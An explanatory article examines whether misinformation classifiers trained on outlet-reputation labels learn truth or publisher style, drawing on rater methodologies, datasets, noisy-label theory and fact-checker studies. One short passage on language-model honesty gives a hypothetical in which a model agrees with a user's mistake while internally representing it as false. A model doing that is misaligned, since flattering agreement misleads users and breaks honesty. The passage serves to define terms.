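# Whether misinformation detectors trained on outlet reputation learn truth or style

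## Outlet ratings, checked articles and checked claims

A misinformation detector is a program that reads a news article or social media post and estimates whether it is misinformation. Researchers build detectors because false stories appear faster than human fact-checkers can examine them. Most detectors learn from a large collection of texts, each labeled with a term such as "reliable" or "unreliable", by finding the wording that goes with each label. In many of these collections, the label comes from the reputation of the outlet (the news publisher or site that ran the text), and nobody has checked the text itself.

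For *Truth of Varying Shades*, a study of the language of fake news, Rashkin, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected 17,869 articles from a website called Activist Report. They labeled every article propaganda because a US News & World Report list classified the site as a propaganda outlet. An accurate article about a court ruling, for example, would have received the same label. The team then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes, on a sample of these articles, and nothing in the training data would have marked the accurate article as different.

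A classifier trained this way may learn something about falsehood, or it may learn only how Activist Report writes and which subjects it covers. Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018) asked which of the two such systems learn in *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*. A detector that has learned house style will flag true stories from disreputable sites, and it will pass false stories that a respectable paper prints by mistake or that a forger writes in the paper's style.

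### Three levels of label

*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) sorts misinformation datasets by whether the labels apply to claims, articles or outlets.

A claim label is a verdict on one statement. Fact-checking organisations routinely produce these. PolitiFact, for instance, rates quotes from public figures on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". An article label is a verdict on whether what a whole article asserts is true, and someone has to check that particular article to give it. This is hard because an article makes many claims, and twenty accurate sentences may surround one lie. An outlet label is a rating of a publisher's general record, which researchers then apply to everything the publisher puts out.

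Labeling claims or articles takes expert time for every item, which limits the size of the datasets. LIAR, a well-known collection of PolitiFact verdicts, has about 12,800 short statements. Five BuzzFeed journalists checked the 1,627 articles in another early set. Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues (2023) assessed 1,000 articles one by one. Some claim-level sets are far larger (CREDBANK has 60 million tweets), but they used paid crowd workers instead of experts.

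Fact-checking takes money and time, and it is also selective. Fact-checkers tend to choose stories that have already drawn attention and can be verified, so they leave out opinion, speculation and obscure falsehoods. In *NELA-GT-2018*, Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019) give the Drudge Report as an example of what a collection built from social media would miss, since 4% of its visits came through social media links and 83% were direct. They add that news can mislead without a fabricated claim, through missing context or loaded language, which a true-or-false verdict may not capture.

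They instead gave each article its outlet's label, an approach that machine learning researchers call distant supervision. This takes much less labelling work. Nørregaard and colleagues gathered 713,534 articles from 194 outlets, 154 of which already had a rating. A new article from a rated outlet can also be labelled as soon as it appears. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the social network X, labels posts by the outlets they link to because no verdict on a post's claim exists when the platform first recommends it. The study acknowledges that these labels measure the credibility of the publishing outlet.

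Copying an outlet's label onto its articles requires a fairly modest assumption, which Verhoeven and colleagues state in terms of distributions. They assume that the factuality of an article from a reliable outlet is "stochastically higher" than that of an article from a less reliable one. This means that, whatever standard of accuracy one sets, an article drawn at random from the reliable outlet is at least as likely to meet it. The assumption doesn't establish whether any particular article is accurate. An unreliable outlet may run accurate stories to look trustworthy, and a reliable one may run sensational pieces to draw readers. Training, however, treats the label as though it belonged to each article.

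### How the raters rate

Two raters matter most for this research, Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) and NewsGuard.

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is an independent American site that has reviewed 10,808 outlets, according to its *About This Data*. *MEDIAREF* (2026), a project on background checks of news outlets, describes MBFC's reports as the work of volunteers. MBFC's *Methodology* also mentions researchers, contractors and editors, and gives one primary editor the final say. A reviewer must look at at least ten headlines and five full stories.

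NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sources, says in its *FAQ* that it covers more than 35,000 sources in nine countries and has about 50 journalists working as analysts. According to its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, an analyst judges the site on nine criteria, drafts a report and asks the site for comment if it looks likely to fail any of them. Editors then review the result. A site gets either all of the points for a criterion or none, and NewsGuard rates it "unreliable" if its total is below 60 out of 100.

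Both raters publish their weights. Lined up roughly by subject, they look like this:

| What the rater looks at | MBFC factual score | NewsGuard score |
|---|---|---|
| False content | 40% (failed fact checks) | 22 points |
| Sourcing and responsible presentation | 25% | 18 points |
| Transparency about owners, funding, authors and the like | 25% | 25 points |
| One-sidedness, or opinion passed off as news | 10% | 12.5 points |
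| Correcting errors | no separate weight | 12.5 points |
| Deceptive headlines | no separate weight | 10 points |

So false content makes up less than half of either score, and less than a quarter of NewsGuard's, though sourcing and headlines also bear on accuracy. MBFC marks each category from 0 (best) to 10 (worst) and takes the weighted average. An outlet with no failed fact checks and the worst possible marks elsewhere would get 6.0 ("Mixed"), while one with ten failed fact checks and perfect marks elsewhere would get 4.0 ("Mostly Factual"). Probably no real outlet is at either extreme, but the example shows how much the factual score can change for reasons other than falsehood. The fact-check component is also a raw count over five years, and the published method doesn't divide it by how much the outlet publishes or how often fact-checkers look at it.

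NewsGuard's scale works similarly. A site that hides its owners and authors, leaves advertising unmarked, runs no corrections and mixes opinion into its news would score 55 and count as unreliable, even if it passed the criterion on false content. A site that failed only that criterion would score 78 and count as "Generally Credible". In practice, such a site can also lose the 18 points for responsible presentation, which would leave it with 60, the lowest score that doesn't count as unreliable.

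These criteria are reasonable for rating outlets, since a reader deciding whether to trust a site has good reason to care who owns it. Media Bias/Fact Check warns that outlets in its "Questionable" category need fact-checking article by article, and asks researchers to use its data at the level of the outlet. The problem arises when researchers take a score based partly on ownership pages and bylines and use it as the "truth" that a classifier has to predict from an article's text.

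MBFC has become the usual choice in research, partly because its ratings are free to consult. It cites a count of 372 scholarly papers that refer to it or use it, 263 of them about misinformation. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) opposes this practice. The weights above apply to MBFC reviews since January 2025. Labels in the older datasets come from an earlier method, which Nørregaard and colleagues describe as an average of four scores, for biased wording, factual accuracy and sourcing, choice of stories, and political affiliation.

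### Two datasets built from outlet labels

The collection that Rashkin and colleagues made in 2017 is known in later work as LUN (for "Labelled Unreliable News") or TSHP-17, after its four classes: trusted, satire, hoax and propaganda. It draws on eight sources. The satire comes from The Onion, The Borowitz Report and Clickhole, the hoaxes from American News and DC Gazette, and the propaganda from The Natural News and Activist Report. The trusted articles come from Gigaword, an archive of news agency and newspaper text. Gigaword contains several outlets but is counted here as one source.

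Rashkin and colleagues list about 74,000 articles in all. The usually cited figure of 20,000 is the size of the training set, which has equal numbers from each class. A separate test set has 3,000 articles. The team took the two sets from different sources so that a classifier could not succeed on the test by recognising an author from the training set. This was a sensible precaution that many later studies did not take, but it left the training set with a single outlet for each of the three untrustworthy classes. All the satire comes from The Onion, all the hoaxes from American News and all the propaganda from Activist Report, so a classifier cannot learn from this set to distinguish the class from the outlet.

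NELA-GT is a series of much larger collections, built by scraping the news feeds of a fixed list of outlets twice a day and keeping whatever appeared, whether or not anyone shared it. The 2018 release has 713,534 articles. *NELA-GT-2019* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2020) has 1.12 million from 260 outlets, *NELA-GT-2020* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2021) has nearly 1.8 million from 519, and *NELA-GT-2022* (Gruppi, Horne and Adali, 2022) has 1,778,361 from 361. The 2022 release averages about 4,900 articles per outlet, while MBFC now requires a reviewer to read five stories from an outlet.

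The first release combined labels from eight assessors. NewsGuard's labels dropped out in 2019, after the company put its ratings behind a paywall, and by 2022 only MBFC's remained. Gruppi and colleagues used a simple rule to turn MBFC's ratings into labels for a classifier. An outlet is unreliable if MBFC lists it under conspiracy or pseudoscience, or rates its factual reporting low or very low. It is mixed if the factual rating is mixed, and reliable if the rating is high or very high.

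Verhoeven and colleagues, who reuse the NELA articles, convert the same ratings differently. They count an outlet as unreliable if MBFC lists it under questionable sources, conspiracy and pseudoscience, or satire, and as reliable otherwise. An outlet with a mixed factual record that MBFC does not list under any of those headings is therefore "mixed" in one study and "reliable" in the other.

### How a classifier learns, and how researchers score it

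The first step in building a classifier is to turn each article into numbers. The 2017 study did this with an old, reliable method, counting every word and every run of two or three words, then scaling the counts so that phrases common to all articles matter less. The learning algorithm gives each phrase a weight for each class and adjusts the weights until the program's answers agree with the labels as often as possible. To classify an article, the program adds up the weights of the article's phrases and picks the class with the highest total. Newer systems start from a language model that has already processed a great deal of text and adjust some or all of its internal weights in a similar way. In the basic set-up, the program receives only an article's text and a label, and does not look anything up.

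Researchers then test the classifier on articles they kept out of training, usually chosen at random. Verhoeven and colleagues, for example, use roughly 70% of the articles for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for testing. A random split puts articles from the same outlets in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can do well by recognising outlets. A held-out-outlet test removes that particular advantage by using test articles only from outlets that are absent from the training set.

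Studies of these detectors often report an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and runs from 0 to 1. For the unreliable class, precision is the share of articles the classifier called unreliable that carry that label, and recall is the share of articles with that label that the classifier caught. Researchers can also compute F1 for the reliable class. When one class is much larger than the other, F1 for the larger class can be high even if the classifier has learned nothing. For example, if 900 of 1,000 test articles are labelled reliable, a program that ignores the text and calls 900 articles reliable at random will be right about 810 of them on average. Its precision and recall for the reliable class are then both 0.9, so its F1 is also 0.9.

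The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, guards against this by using all four kinds of outcome. With TP and TN for correct positive and negative answers, and FP and FN for the two kinds of error, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

In the example, the numerator is 810 × 10 − 90 × 90 = 0, so the classifier scores 0, the same as guessing. A perfect classifier scores 1. The third measure, AUROC, applies to classifiers that output a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unreliable article gets a higher score than a randomly chosen reliable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

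All three compare the classifier's answers with the labels in the test set. When those labels come from outlet ratings, a perfect score means the classifier matched the rating of every article's outlet. How well the score measures veracity depends on how well the ratings fit individual articles.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Rashkin and colleagues arranged the four classes in the 2017 dataset by both the quality of the information and whether the author means to deceive, which are separate questions. Satire and hoaxes are both false, but satirists expect readers to notice, while hoaxers hope they won't. Propaganda often contains a good deal of truth. A reporter who repeats an official's mistake in good faith has written something false without meaning to deceive.

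The same distinction applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which developers also train and test with labels for true and false statements. A model is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if what it says matches what it internally represents as true. A model that learned a popular myth as true from its training text, and repeats it, is honest but untruthful. A model that agrees with a user's mistake while internally representing the statement as false is neither. A model can also be truthful by accident, if it outputs a sentence that it represents as false but that happens to be true. Anyone with good evidence about the world can check truthfulness from the output alone, but checking honesty also requires evidence about what the model represents as true.

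## What a classifier can learn from an outlet's label

If every training article is labeled by its outlet's reputation, a classifier with unlimited articles and a perfect learning algorithm would learn the probability that an article with a given text came from an outlet labeled unreliable.

Write X for the text of an article, S for the outlet that published it, and V for its veracity, which is either true or false. (A single verdict per article keeps the algebra short.) Write r(s) for the label of outlet s, with 1 for unreliable and 0 for reliable. The classifier receives X and has to predict r(S). Under the usual ways of penalising errors in training, the best possible prediction is the probability that the label is 1 given the text:

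P(r(S) = 1 | X) = Σₛ P(S = s | X) × r(s).

The classifier estimates how likely each outlet is to have published the text, then adds up the probabilities for the unreliable ones. The article's veracity, V, does not appear in the formula, though it could still matter indirectly. If the classifier also received V, the best prediction would be Σₛ P(S = s | X, V) × r(s), which differs from the first only if V changes the odds on which outlet published the text. Once a byline or a stock phrase has identified the outlet, adding V does not change the prediction.

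*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a September 2018 Daily Mail report that Roy Moore, a failed Senate candidate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. The report was reliable and closely resembled what the BBC published that day. It still carries the label "unreliable" because Media Bias/Fact Check gives the Daily Mail a low factual rating.

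### Two outlets, 2,000 articles

An example with made-up numbers shows how far the two tasks can differ. Two outlets publish 1,000 articles each, and 3% of the articles are false at the outlet rated reliable, compared with 30% at the outlet rated unreliable.

| | True articles | False articles |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable outlet | 970 | 30 |
| Unreliable outlet | 700 | 300 |

A classifier that identified every article's outlet, and nothing else, would score 100% against the outlet labels. Against veracity, it would correctly classify the 970 true articles from the first outlet and the 300 false ones from the second, so its accuracy would be 1,270 out of 2,000, or 63.5%. Labelling every article "true" would give an accuracy of 83.5%.

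Of the 1,000 articles the classifier flags, 300 are false, so its precision is 30%. It catches 300 of the 330 false articles, a recall of 91%. Its AUROC is about 0.745, and all of its advantage over chance comes from scoring the two outlets differently. Within either outlet, every article gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. A reader who saw only the overall AUROC could mistake it for moderate skill at spotting false articles.

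Conversely, a perfect fact-checker that flagged exactly the 330 false articles would agree with the outlet labels on the same 1,270 articles, scoring 63.5% against them. Training on outlet labels would therefore move a classifier away from perfect fact-checking and towards recognising the outlet.

### Why more data does not correct the labels

One could reply that outlet labels are just noisy, and that learning algorithms cope well with noise. In the example, 36.5% of the labels are wrong about veracity, and Angluin and Laird (1988) proved in *Learning From Noisy Examples* that a learner with enough examples can tolerate any error rate below one half.

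They illustrate the setting with a customs officer who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of searches, some of which give the wrong verdict. Say each verdict is wrong with probability q, whoever the traveller is. A rule that misjudges a fraction d of travellers will disagree with the recorded verdicts at a rate of

d(1 − q) + (1 − d)q = q + d(1 − 2q).

The correct rule disagrees at rate q. If q is below one half, every bad rule disagrees more often, and with enough travellers the officer can see the difference. The officer needs more travellers as q gets closer to one half.

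In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues let the two classes have different rates of label error, provided the rates add up to less than 1. They adjust the penalties used in training to compensate. With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, the classifier's error then approaches the lowest that clean labels would allow. On one artificial dataset, their methods passed 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

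The two-outlet example looks easy by these standards. The label is wrong for 700 of the 1,670 true articles (42%) and 30 of the 330 false ones (9%). These rates add up to 51%, well below the limit.

Both results assume that, among articles of the same veracity, wording does not help predict which labels are wrong. Outlet labels violate this assumption, because every true article in the second outlet's house style is mislabelled and no true article in the first outlet's style is. Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, call errors that depend on the features "noisy not at random", and point out that a low average error rate can hide regions where errors are dense. Here the wrong labels all fall within one style, which has no correctly labelled true articles to outweigh them.

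Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, have a formula that covers this case. For a given text x, let t(x) be the probability that the article is true. Let a(x) be the chance that a true article with this text gets the label "unreliable", and b(x) the chance that a false one gets "reliable". The probability of the label "reliable" is then

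(1 − a(x)) × t(x) + b(x) × (1 − t(x)).

If a(x) and b(x) add up to 1, this reduces to b(x), and t(x) drops out. Menon and colleagues assume this away, since a classifier can't learn about the truth from a label unconnected to it. But it happens whenever a text identifies its outlet. At an unreliable outlet, a true article always gets the wrong label and a false one never does, so a(x) is 1, b(x) is 0, and the label is "unreliable" whatever t(x) is. Training on more articles then gives a better estimate of a quantity that doesn't depend on whether the article is true.

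There is probably no general technique that gets around this. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) proved that when errors depend on both the input and the true class, learning from noisy samples alone is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions about the data. The problem also occurs outside news. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a statistical test showed that label errors in Clothing1M, a popular real-world dataset, depend on the input.

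### When outlet labels do carry veracity

A proof from particle physics shows that outlet labels can work very well under one set of conditions. Physicists want to know whether a jet of particles started from a quark or a gluon. They can't label individual jets in real data, but they can collect two samples with different proportions of each kind. In *Classification without labels*, Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017) proved that the best classifier for telling the two samples apart is also the best for telling quark jets from gluon jets, even if nobody knows the proportions.

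Applied to news, each outlet is a mixture of true and false articles. Suppose that false articles read alike at both outlets, and so do true ones. Let L be the number of times likelier a given text is among false articles than among true ones. With the rates from the example, the text is

(0.30 L + 0.70) / (0.03 L + 0.97)

times as likely to appear at the unreliable outlet as at the reliable one. This ratio rises steadily with L, from 0.72 when L is zero towards a limit of 10. So ranking articles by how much they resemble the unreliable outlet gives the same order as ranking them by how likely they are to be false. In effect, the errors in the labels are now of the harmless kind that Natarajan and colleagues studied, because the text gives no clue to the outlet except through veracity. Bonnet-Guerrini and Petersen (2026), in *Multiclass Classification without Labels via Posterior Simplex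 Geometry*, extend the result to more than two classes, and recovered the hidden classes in three image datasets by training only on which mixture each image came from.

The condition is demanding because false articles must differ from true ones in the same way within each outlet as they do across outlets, and the outlets must not differ in anything else. Real outlets also differ in their bylines, subjects and phrasing. A classifier will weight these differences and any signs of falsehood by how well each predicts the outlet. In the example, an unmistakable sign of falsehood would make the unreliable outlet 10 times more likely. A byline that only one outlet uses would identify the outlet with certainty, so the sign of falsehood would add no further information.

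If two equally large groups of articles differ only in their share of false articles, no classifier can tell them apart with an accuracy above 50% plus half the difference between the two shares. In the example, the maximum is 63.5%. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on articles from NELA-GT-2018, with equal numbers from each class. On a random split, it matched the outlet labels 96.9% of the time. For truth or falsity alone to explain that result, the share of false articles would have to be about 94 percentage points higher at the unreliable outlets than at the reliable ones. That is hard to believe, because the unreliable outlets also run ordinary reports like the one about Roy Moore.

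Zhou and colleagues tested the alternative explanation directly by shuffling the ratings among the outlets at random, so that a label reflected only which outlet an article came from, and training again. RoBERTa still reached 95.0%. When it received only headlines, the gap between real and shuffled ratings was wider (85.2% versus 74.4%). A headline reveals less about the outlet, so the model presumably relied more on features that unreliable outlets share. Those features could be signs of falsehood, but they could equally be topics or a sensational headline style.

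Verhoeven and colleagues report contrary evidence. They removed duplicates from the NELA articles, masked outlets' references to themselves, and trained a model to identify which of 488 outlets published each article. Its MCC was only 0.18, compared with 0.46 for the same kind of model predicting reliability. They conclude that recognising outlets can't fully explain the reliability scores. That seems right for exact identification, and the result suggests that cleaning the text helps. But the formula at the start of this section doesn't require identifying the exact outlet. A classifier can confuse one conspiracy site with another and still predict the right label, since both sites have the same one. It only has to recognise the kind of outlet, which is different from judging whether an article is true.

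### Shortcut learning

Machine learning researchers call this failure shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. As a demonstration, they trained a neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the positions changed, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like.

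At least three rules would have fitted the training pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A random test set drawn from the same pictures can't show which rule a network has learned; the test needs pictures for which the rules give different answers. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets rarely remove shortcuts, because the additional data usually contains the same bias that created them. The most common training penalty also encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

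One of their cases closely resembles training on outlet labels. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there in its predictions. A classifier trained on outlet labels could similarly learn to identify the outlet and predict its reliability rating.

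The problem is worse for news than for X-rays. Each X-ray had its own diagnosis, so a classifier that truly recognised pneumonia would have outscored one that recognised hospitals. With outlet labels the order is reversed, and in the example the outlet detector scores 100% while the perfect fact-checker scores 63.5%. Although recognising the outlet is a shortcut relative to what researchers hope to measure, it is the correct solution for the labels they actually use, so a better learning algorithm will find it more reliably.

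### What the text alone cannot settle

Even article labels would leave a limit on what a classifier can learn from wording. Consider two sentences:

- The council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library.
- The council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to expand the Elm Street library.

The sentences "The council voted on Tuesday to close the library" and "The council voted on Tuesday to expand the library" have the same tone, length and structure, and a reporter could have written either, but at most one is true. A classifier might rate the first as more plausible because councils close libraries more often than they expand them, but that is a guess based on councils in general. Checking whether either sentence is true requires knowing what this council did on Tuesday.

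Lying may affect a writer's style, which experiments can test, but a writer who is honestly mistaken has no reason to write differently from one who is correct.

A large language model may have learned many facts from its training text, and a system with a search engine could look up the vote. Both can use more than style, so the limit does not apply to them in the same way. But training on outlet labels does little to reward the use of facts. If the same outlet published both sentences, both would carry the same label, so telling them apart would not reduce the model's training error.

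### Estimating outlets and claims together

Other research also assumes that reliable outlets publish more truth, but estimates the reliability of outlets and the truth of claims together. An early example is TruthFinder, a 2007 algorithm that treats a website as trustworthy if its facts are probably right, and a fact as probably right if trustworthy websites state it. Repeated estimation can resolve this circularity when many sites make claims about the same things.

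Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied the idea at Google to 2.8 billion facts from the web. Software first reduces each page to simple statements with a subject, an attribute and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". In its basic form, the method then runs as follows:

1. Give every source the same starting accuracy A, for example 0.8.
2. For each question, such as Obama's nationality, let each source vote for the value it states. A vote has weight ln(nA / (1 − A)), where n is the number of possible wrong answers, so accurate sources count for more.
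3. Add up the votes for each value and convert the totals into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each total and dividing by the sum over all possible values.
4. Set each source's new accuracy to the average probability of the values it states.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the numbers settle.

In the worked example, four pages give Obama's nationality as USA and two give it as Kenya. If every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible wrong answers, each vote weighs 2.7. USA therefore scores 10.8 and Kenya 5.4, which gives them probabilities of 0.995 and 0.004. Step 4 then lowers the estimated accuracy of the two pages that gave Kenya, so their votes on every other question count for less in the next round.

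The full version adds a layer for mistakes by the extraction software, which are far more common than mistakes on the pages themselves. In the same case, five extraction programs read eight pages and produced twelve votes for each country. The model breaks the tie by also estimating how reliable each program is.

Dong and colleagues checked the results by examining 100 websites with scores above 0.9, and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of the 85 ranked high on PageRank, Google's measure of how well linked a page is. Fifteen popular gossip sites all landed in the bottom half for trust. When the team set the starting accuracies from Freebase, a public database of facts, instead of using a default, one measure of how well the model ranked true statements above false ones rose from 0.44 to 0.69.

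House style doesn't affect the method's verdicts, because the extraction step discards it. A source's reputation doesn't settle the verdict on its claims either, since other sources can outvote it. But the method assumes that each question has one right answer, which suits a date of birth better than a list of someone's children. It also assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the alternatives, whereas real falsehoods tend to cluster on one popular version.

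Above all, it treats sources as independent, but news sites routinely copy from each other and from agencies. If five sites copied the Kenya claim from one another and only two others independently reported USA, Kenya would outscore USA 13.5 to 5.4. Methods for detecting copying existed in 2015, but Dong and colleagues considered running them on billions of pages an open problem.

The method also needs several sources that address the same question, and fresh news often has only one. If a claim has a single vote of weight ln(nA / (1 − A)) and its n alternatives have no votes, the probability that the claim is true is exactly A, the accuracy of the source. For an exclusive story, joint estimation therefore gives the same kind of answer as an outlet label, which is that the article is as credible as its publisher.

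## How often articles match their outlet's rating

The two-outlet example assumed that 30% of articles were false at the unreliable outlet and 3% at the reliable one. Measuring the real rates requires choosing articles without regard to how suspicious they look, then checking every one. Fact-checking organisations' archives are too selective to provide these rates, and the samples that have been chosen this way are tiny compared with the training datasets.

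### A panel of fact-checkers

The most useful sample comes from *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, by a New York University group (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023). Their experiments needed verdicts on stories less than two days old, which fact-checking organisations were unlikely to have checked yet. They chose not to use the outlet's reputation as a substitute.

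On 31 days between November 2019 and February 2020, researchers took the most popular article of the previous 24 hours from each of five groups of outlets. Two groups were mainstream sites, one liberal and one conservative, drawn from the 100 most-read news sites in the United States. The other three came from an earlier research list of low-quality sites, which the researchers divided into liberal, conservative and no clear leaning. Six professional fact-checkers from national news organisations rated the articles' central claims as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Usually five of them rated each article, and the most common answer became the verdict. They found 102 of the 155 articles true and 37 false or misleading, and reached no clear verdict on 16.

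A companion paper by Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, *An Ecologically and Externally Valid Approach to Assessing Belief in Popular Misinformation*, lists the articles with their verdicts. An earlier version of the search study, *Do Your Own Research*, by Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, adds that all but two of the false or misleading stories came from low-quality outlets. If that holds for all 155 articles, the split looks like this:

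| Outlets | False or misleading, out of 31 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality, conservative | 20 | 65% |
| Low-quality, liberal | 6 | 19% |
| Low-quality, no clear leaning | 9 or 10 | about 30% |
| Mainstream, conservative | 1 | 3% |
| Mainstream, liberal | 0 or 1 | 0–3% |

In total, 35 or 36 of the 93 articles from low-quality outlets were false or misleading, a little under 40%, compared with one or two of the 62 from mainstream outlets. The invented rates of 30% and 3% were fairly close to these.

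Outlet quality strongly predicts veracity, but between 42 and 47 of the 93 articles from low-quality outlets, about half, were true. One of these true articles reported that Montana's governor had dropped out of the presidential race. Zhou and colleagues found another example, an accurate Daily Mail report on Roy Moore's lawsuit that was labelled "unreliable".

Calling every article from a low-quality outlet false and every article from a mainstream outlet true would be right for 65% to 69% of the 139 articles with a clear verdict. Calling all 139 true would be right for 73%. The comparison depends on the mix of articles, and the team deliberately drew three of its five daily stories from low-quality outlets. With fewer articles from those outlets, both methods would be right more often.

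Zhou and colleagues' model was 96.9% accurate. It could have reached that accuracy solely by telling true articles from false ones only if the shares of false articles at the two kinds of outlet differed by about 94 percentage points. In this sample they differed by about 35 points, or about 52 if every article without a verdict is counted as false. Zhou and colleagues' data came from different outlets and years, but that probably isn't enough to explain so large a discrepancy.

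The sample contains only the most popular article from each group each day, so it can't show whether 38% is too high or too low for low-quality outlets overall. A site's most popular story may well be more lurid than its average one, in which case the true rate of falsehood would be lower. The rate could also be higher, if popular stories are more often about real events that everyone is following.

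### One label, several error rates

Among articles from low-quality conservative outlets, 20 of 31 were false or misleading, compared with 6 of 31 from low-quality liberal outlets. Labeling all of these articles "unreliable" would therefore be wrong about a third of the time for the conservative group and most of the time for the liberal group. With so few articles the percentages are rough, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. It may not hold for conservative and liberal sites in general, because the liberal group had only six outlets.

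Outlet labels can also give opposite ratings to articles that spread the same false story. In early January 2020, an article in the low-quality conservative group reported that Australian police had arrested nearly 200 people for deliberately starting bushfires. Two days later, a mainstream conservative outlet ran a piece suggesting that two dozen arson arrests, rather than climate change, explained the fires. The fact-checkers judged both false or misleading. Training on outlet labels would teach a classifier that the first was unreliable and the second reliable.

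Some of the true verdicts may surprise a reader who sees only the headlines. For example, the panel gave a true verdict to a low-quality liberal article headlined "Everything is falling apart for Donald Trump in real time". The fact-checkers judged the central claim, so a heavily slanted article could still be rated true. The outlet raters consider slant part of what makes news unreliable. Someone who agrees with them could reasonably say that the outlet label was right about this article and that the verdict should have taken the slant into account.

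Verhoeven and colleagues came closer to testing that broader idea. They read 157 articles from their cleaned version of the NELA data, sampled across outlet classes and political leanings, and asked whether each one, on its own, violated common journalistic norms. They judged 30 of them (19%) likely or almost certainly not credible. Of those 30, 26 came from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check lists as "Questionable" or, less often, "Conspiracy-Pseudoscience".

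These annotations are good evidence that articles breaking journalistic norms are concentrated at low-rated outlets. They are weaker evidence about veracity, because the annotators did not fact-check the articles. An article can quote its sources properly and keep a neutral tone while repeating something false. The annotators' judgement also resembles the one outlet raters make when they read a sample of a site's stories, so we should expect some agreement between the two.

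Of the 30 bad articles, 26 (87%) came from low-rated outlets. This doesn't show what share of those outlets' articles were bad, or how often their labels were wrong, because both depend on how many of the 157 articles came from low-rated outlets. If half did, about a third of the low-rated outlets' articles failed the test, and the other two thirds had the wrong label.

Among the annotated articles, misinformation from conspiracy and pseudoscience outlets was almost entirely confined to the topics for which Media Bias/Fact Check had marked the outlet down. A site rated low for its vaccine coverage might therefore report on an election much as other outlets do. All of the non-credible articles from outlets labelled reliable came from outlets with a factual rating of "mixed" or lower. The rule used by Gruppi and colleagues would have kept these outlets out of the reliable class, so some of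 the mismatch between articles and ratings depends on where researchers set the cutoff.

### How firm the verdicts are

Verdicts on individual articles also contain errors. Agreement within the NYU panel had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Aslett and colleagues call this "quite low", though slightly higher than in other studies where professionals rated a similar mix of articles.

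*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021), a second study by the same group, tested whether ordinary readers can stand in for professional fact-checkers. It used 135 popular articles from low-quality outlets, each rated within 72 hours of publication. An individual fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time (Tech Policy Press, *A Modest Ox*, 2021). The fact-checkers relied on internet research alone, and would presumably agree more often with time for a full investigation.

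Much of the disagreement seems to be about low-quality outlets. In the first study, the panel reached no clear verdict on 11 of the 62 articles from low-quality partisan sites, compared with 1 of the 31 from mainstream conservative ones. Many of the undecided articles had headlines closer to commentary than to news, such as one about Donald Trump's allies in the Senate being "backed into a no-win corner", which is hard to judge as true or false.

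Verhoeven and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to rate how subjective the NELA articles were on a five-point scale. It rated about 73% of them "mixed" or higher, and reliable outlets also published plenty of opinion and discussion. Much of the news may therefore have no clear true-or-false verdict to compare with the outlet's label.

Researchers would have less need for outlet labels if ordinary readers could supply article verdicts cheaply. Godel and colleagues collected 12,883 ratings from the public, about 90 for each article. Crowds of randomly chosen people agreed with the fact-checkers less than 63% of the time, and crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine learning methods for combining the answers reached 68%, compared with a benchmark of 69.4% for a single professional on the same articles.

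Allen and colleagues were much more optimistic in a 2021 paper in *Science Advances*. They found that small, politically balanced crowds who read only the headline and opening sentence agreed with fact-checkers about as well as fact-checkers agreed with one another. Tech Policy Press suggests that the choice of articles could explain much of the difference. Allen and colleagues used stories that Facebook's systems had flagged, from both mainstream and low-quality outlets, and many were months or years old. Recognising a reputable outlet helps readers judge such a mixture, but reputation helps much less when every article comes from a low-quality outlet, as in the study by Godel and colleagues, and readers have to judge the story itself.

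### Why agreement between raters doesn't settle the matter

A common defence of outlet ratings is that independent raters largely agree. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated highly with one another. Verhoeven and colleagues cite three earlier studies to support the claim that Media Bias/Fact Check's labels correlate well with professional fact-checking sources.

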